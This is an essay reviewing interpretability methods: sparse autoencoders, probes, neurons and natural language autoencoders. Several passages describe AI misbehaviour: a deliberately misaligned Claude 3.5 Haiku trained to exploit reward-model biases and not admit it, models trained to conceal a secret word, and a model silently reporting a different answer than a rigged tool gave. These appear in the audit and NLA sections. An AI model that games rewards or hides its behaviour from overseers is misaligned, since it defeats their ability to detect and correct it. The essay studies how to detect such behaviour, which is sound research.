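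Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025, when it tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from their training data. Single latents did much worse. Probes that combined about 20 latents fitted the training data but generalised less well than ordinary probes. The team later described a broader move from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving practical safety problems directly in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

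A correct dictionary could do worse than a probe in such a comparison, because "harmful" is the researchers' category and the model might instead have separate variables for weapons, fraud and self-harm. A probe learns whatever mixture best fits the researchers' examples, while a single latent would cover only one part of the category. This explanation is weaker for 20 latents, which together could have covered the parts. They did poorly on new kinds of request, which fits earlier findings about missing concepts and absorption.

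### Steering towards known concepts

Early steering comparisons also went badly for SAEs. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark whose title announces that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", a model has to follow an instruction while working in a given concept, such as baseball. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three counts, and the overall score is

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

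An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but if any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. A latent that forces baseball into every sentence but ruins the English therefore scores zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that poor labels were partly to blame. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They discarded latents with little direct effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. Steering with these latents then worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but still did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

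Jørgensen and Hansen's result suggests that *AxBench* understated what the latents can do. But *AxBench* starts with a concept and looks for a latent, while they kept the pairs of concepts and latents that matched best. So some latents steer well, but a dictionary may not have a good one for the concept someone needs. Their method also requires labelled text, and not needing labels is one of the main attractions of SAEs.

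CLaS-Bench (Lamsiyah et al., 2026) tests methods for controlling the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. One method takes the average activation on text in the target language and subtracts the average on other text. It scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance. A method that does the same with the strengths of latents scored 42.3.

With z for the latent strengths, D for the matrix of directions and e for the reconstruction error, the two methods are related by

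mean(h in A) − mean(h in B) = D[mean(z in A) − mean(z in B)] + [mean(e in A) − mean(e in B)]

where A is text in the target language and B is other text. If the SAE version used all the latents at the same layer, the last term would be the only difference between the methods. A gap of 42 points would then mean that the error contained much of the information about language. But the reported scores come from layer 20 for the ordinary method and layer 25 for the SAE, so the layer could explain some or all of the gap.

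### Finding concepts nobody asked for

All these tests start with a concept the researcher already has in mind. Peng and colleagues argued in their 2025 position paper that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, and that this distinction separates most of the negative results from the positive ones. In one positive example, researchers train an SAE on vectors that represent news headlines, find the latents that best predict which headlines people click on, and turn those latents' labels into hypotheses about readers. A probe can't do this, because someone has to choose its concept first.

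The example supports the claim that SAEs are useful, but it provides little evidence about whether they are faithful to the language model. The hypotheses are about headlines and readers, so researchers can test them with new headlines whether or not the model that produced the vectors uses the same concepts.

A safety audit is a more relevant test because what the auditor is looking for is inside the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by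 putting chocolate in recipes, and not to admit doing so.

A second language model acted as auditor and had to discover that the first knew these biases had been documented. Access to an SAE trained on general text didn't reliably help. The auditor found latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. In an earlier version of the test, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them.

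Feature dictionaries tend to leave out rare concepts. This seriously limits their use in audits, where the hidden behaviour may come from documents that the auditor doesn't have.

### Does usefulness bear on faithfulness?

Unlike faithfulness, a latent's usefulness depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of a latent for the language of a text. Someone who wants a model to answer in French would strengthen it, while someone building a multilingual search engine would remove it so that documents match by meaning. Either edit could work whether or not the model uses the latent in its computation.

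Poor results are still some evidence that sparse features don't faithfully represent the model's concepts, if the theory predicted good results. Features that matched the model's real concepts should have made learning from a few examples easier, and sparse features mostly didn't. But a probe could outperform them merely because the researchers' concept isn't one of the model's variables.

Research teams' choices about what to work on are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. His reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. These are reasons to want quicker methods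 whether or not latents show what a model knows.

### The case for neurons

Nobody has to ask whether a model has its neurons. In many current models, neuron i of an MLP computes

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

where x is the MLP's input, gᵢ and uᵢ are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The MLP's output is then

y = a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + … + aₙoₙ

with a fixed direction oᵢ for each neuron. This has the same form as a transcoder's output, but it is exact, so there is no reconstruction error. It also involves no second training run whose random seed could change the units. Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed too polysemantic to read.

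In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence about how networks store features. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and had helped produce some of that evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature wherever there was room, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind.

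He blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's late layers on flaws in its architecture, and says weak tools made the problem worse. After he changed the architecture but not the model's size or training data, he judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller networks, one neuron might cover cars in general, while in larger ones separate neurons covered different kinds of car. Superposition would have predicted that neurons in the smaller networks covered arbitrary mixtures of things.

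He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. (He counts a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations as separate poles.) But an OpenAI project that he started in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure. He argues that many neurons that look polysemantic started with one meaning and gradually extended it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

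The idea is appealing here because the history explains why the neuron responds to such different texts. Its main weakness is that if a shared history is enough to make two meanings count as related, very few neurons will count as arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on what he counts as a single thing and how many weak activations he includes. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

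### Does this refute superposition?

A network could still use superposition even if every neuron were easy to read. The online post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition, a claim about how a network stores its features, from polysemanticity, an observation about what neurons respond to. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has five times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. If most of those neurons represent different features, the residual stream would contain more features than dimensions, and the directions the neurons write to couldn't all be at right angles.

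Cammarata's argument is stronger against superposition inside the MLPs, where a few neurons would jointly compute many unrelated things. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) had already weakened that idea in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. They studied a small network that had seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, and traced its behaviour to a mixing of inputs in its noisy residual stream. This removes one apparent example, but larger models might still compute in superposition.

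Other researchers were sceptical of the essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the internal workings of leading models. His objection doesn't contradict the main claim, since a researcher could label every neuron and still not know how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

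Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the idea. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Testing the neurons of a large model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, November 2026) followed the essay with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLPs consist of many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. The team first removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

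This is a rise of 0.058 on the illustrative figures used earlier, where normal loss is 2 and falls by 0.2 for each tenfold increase in compute. The damaged model would be as good as one trained with about half the compute. When OpenAI inserted its SAE into GPT-4, performance fell to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute, though the models and interventions differ too much for a direct comparison. Many neurons also remain. If 5,000 neurons took part at a layer, 390 would be left, compared with the 20 to 200 active latents of a typical SAE.

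The experiment shows that strong activations account for most of a neuron's effect, but not that each one has a clear meaning. To examine meaning, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones respond to it, then grouped its activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tracing connections is better than looking only at the text that activates a neuron, because the neuron may play the same role in two texts that look unrelated, and its connections can indicate which role it has in a particular case.

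AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the team tested these descriptions in three ways. In one test, a judge used a description to distinguish passages that strongly activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test has the same weaknesses as detection scores for latents. A description that is much too broad can still score well, and descriptions of neurons in an untrained network might too.

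The second test is more demanding because it measures effects on the model. The judge used the description to estimate a neuron's activation on each token, and these estimates replaced the real values. The team compared the result with the damage from removing the neuron:

recovery = (loss without neuron − loss with estimates) / (loss without neuron − best achievable loss)

The average recovery was 73%. If removing a neuron raises the loss from 2 to 2.10 and the best replacement brings it back to 2.02, a 73% recovery would give a loss of about 2.04. But the test covers only strong activations, and it checks when a neuron is active, not what it does. Once the judge supplies a number, the model's own weights produce the neuron's effect, even if the description leaves it out.

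In the third test, the agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions can therefore guide a search beyond the examples they were based on, but they may not cover everything else that activates a neuron.

### Neurons or latents?

Earlier comparisons have had mixed results. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SAEs separate concepts better than neurons do, and Jørgensen and Hansen cite its results as evidence that they do. In Marks and colleagues' circuits for subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained more of the model's behaviour than 1,500 neurons did.

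Before Goodfire's experiments, Arora and colleagues had reached a different conclusion on the same task. They used the hidden units inside each MLP, where the nonlinearity gives the individual axes a special role, whereas Marks and colleagues had built their dictionaries on the MLPs' outputs. Using gradients to estimate effects, they found that roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. In questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons corresponded to the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the answer. Much of the SAE's advantage in circuit size may therefore have come from comparing it with MLP outputs instead of hidden units.

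Even so, those steps belonged to groups of neurons. A single neuron is a variable in the computation, but it may be too small a unit for "the city's state", just as one latent may be too small a unit for the day of the week. Neurons also describe only MLPs, so a dictionary may still be needed to provide units for the residual stream and for what attention heads move between tokens.

### Descriptions in plain language

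Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, replace the list of latents with ordinary English. An NLA has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only these passages and predicts the original activation h. Training makes

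loss = ‖h − reconstruction from the text‖²

as small as possible. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a better reconstruction.

This loss does not require the English to be readable or true, and early runs sometimes produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also added a penalty to keep the verbaliser close to that style. The NLAs explained 30 to 40% of the variance after this first stage and 60 to 80% by the end of training.

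The descriptions led to some findings that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the first Russian word. The team therefore looked for and found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

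NLAs also did better than SAEs in the audit of the misaligned Haiku model. Auditors with an NLA could discover the model's knowledge of reward-model biases without access to training data. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the invented Oxford study. Its mention of the study could have come from those weights as well as from the activation. That is fine for an audit, where any true lead helps, but it makes the description poor evidence of what the activation contained. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

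In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested NLAs on models trained to conceal a secret word that the experimenters knew. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of each trained model. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models, so the verbaliser can get quite specific information from activations.

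### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

A sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what it does, as Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Suppose a model has only two activations, one for texts about chess and one for texts about cooking. A verbaliser could write "cooking" for chess and "chess" for cooking, and the reconstructor could learn to reverse the swap. Reconstruction would be perfect even though both descriptions were false. The verbaliser could also write "a chess match in Vienna" for all chess texts, and the reconstructor could ignore "in Vienna".

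*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports versions of both problems. In a public NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2% of the replacements noticeably worsened the reconstruction, so the score depended mostly on the general subject rather than the details.

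The 2% is a minimum, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a check with topics known to be present, it detected only 28%. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the real figure would be about 7.5%, which is still low. Many of the details also seemed to be missing from the activation itself, since probes recovered them much less well than they did the general subject.

The swapped labels appeared in small artificial settings where Dingeto knew the true content of every activation. In all five runs with standard training, the two parts developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstruction depended on. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same text, most of this dependence disappeared, but the true statements were still informative.

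Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in Claude's NLAs, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction. This is good evidence against codes in the choice of words, but weaker evidence against codes in the content, because a description that mentioned cooking to signal something else would still mention cooking in French. On average, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

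*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) identifies a related gap in the training. The score compares a reconstruction only with its target activation, not with alternatives, so a description doesn't have to rule out other accounts. Labels that fit several latents equally well have a similar problem.

Interventions give only partial evidence that a plain-language description is correct. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of its activation to refer to a mouse. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, then added the difference to the model's activation. The model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor can turn English into a direction that affects the output, but the original description could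 still be incomplete or wrong, because a direction for "mouse" might have a similar effect wherever the model was choosing a word.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The model tended to give an even number, against the user's request, when its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even answers. Editing the description from "reward" to "penalty" increased odd answers more than a random direction did. The edit didn't name the desired answer, so the result is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses. Šekrst and Geld still object to calling this a belief, since editing a representation of the instructions would have the same effect.

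### Which objections apply to the rivals?

Most of the objections to dictionaries apply to at least one rival, but none of the rivals has exactly the same problems.

| Objection to dictionaries | Probes | Neurons | NLAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They leave out part of the activity | Yes, everything except the chosen property | Not for MLP outputs, but they omit attention | Yes, 20 to 40% of the variance |
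| Another training run may give other units | Partly, since the direction depends on the examples | Not for a given model | Yes, and even one NLA can describe the same activation differently |
| Labels can be wrong | Yes, if the probe learned a cue that accompanies the concept | Yes | Yes, and there is no separate unit to check |
| The unit may be the wrong size | Less so, since the researcher chooses the concept | Yes | Less so, since the text can combine concepts |
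| The information may be present but unused | Yes | Yes, later layers may ignore it | Yes |

A probe supports the smallest claim, that a chosen property can be read from the model's activations, which is enough for a researcher who only wants to detect that property. Neurons are part of the model, so the most damaging objection to dictionaries, that their units may not exist in the model, doesn't apply to them. Labeling neurons is still a problem, though, and a neuron's existence doesn't show that a particular answer depends on it.

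NLAs are the most expressive of the three and the hardest to check. A latent's encoder is a simple formula, so a researcher can calculate exactly why the latent was active. An NLA's verbaliser is a whole language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. They recommend reading its descriptions for recurring themes and confirming important claims by other methods. SAE latents can serve as one such method. In the team's tests, the latents generally supported the descriptions, though often only in broad terms.
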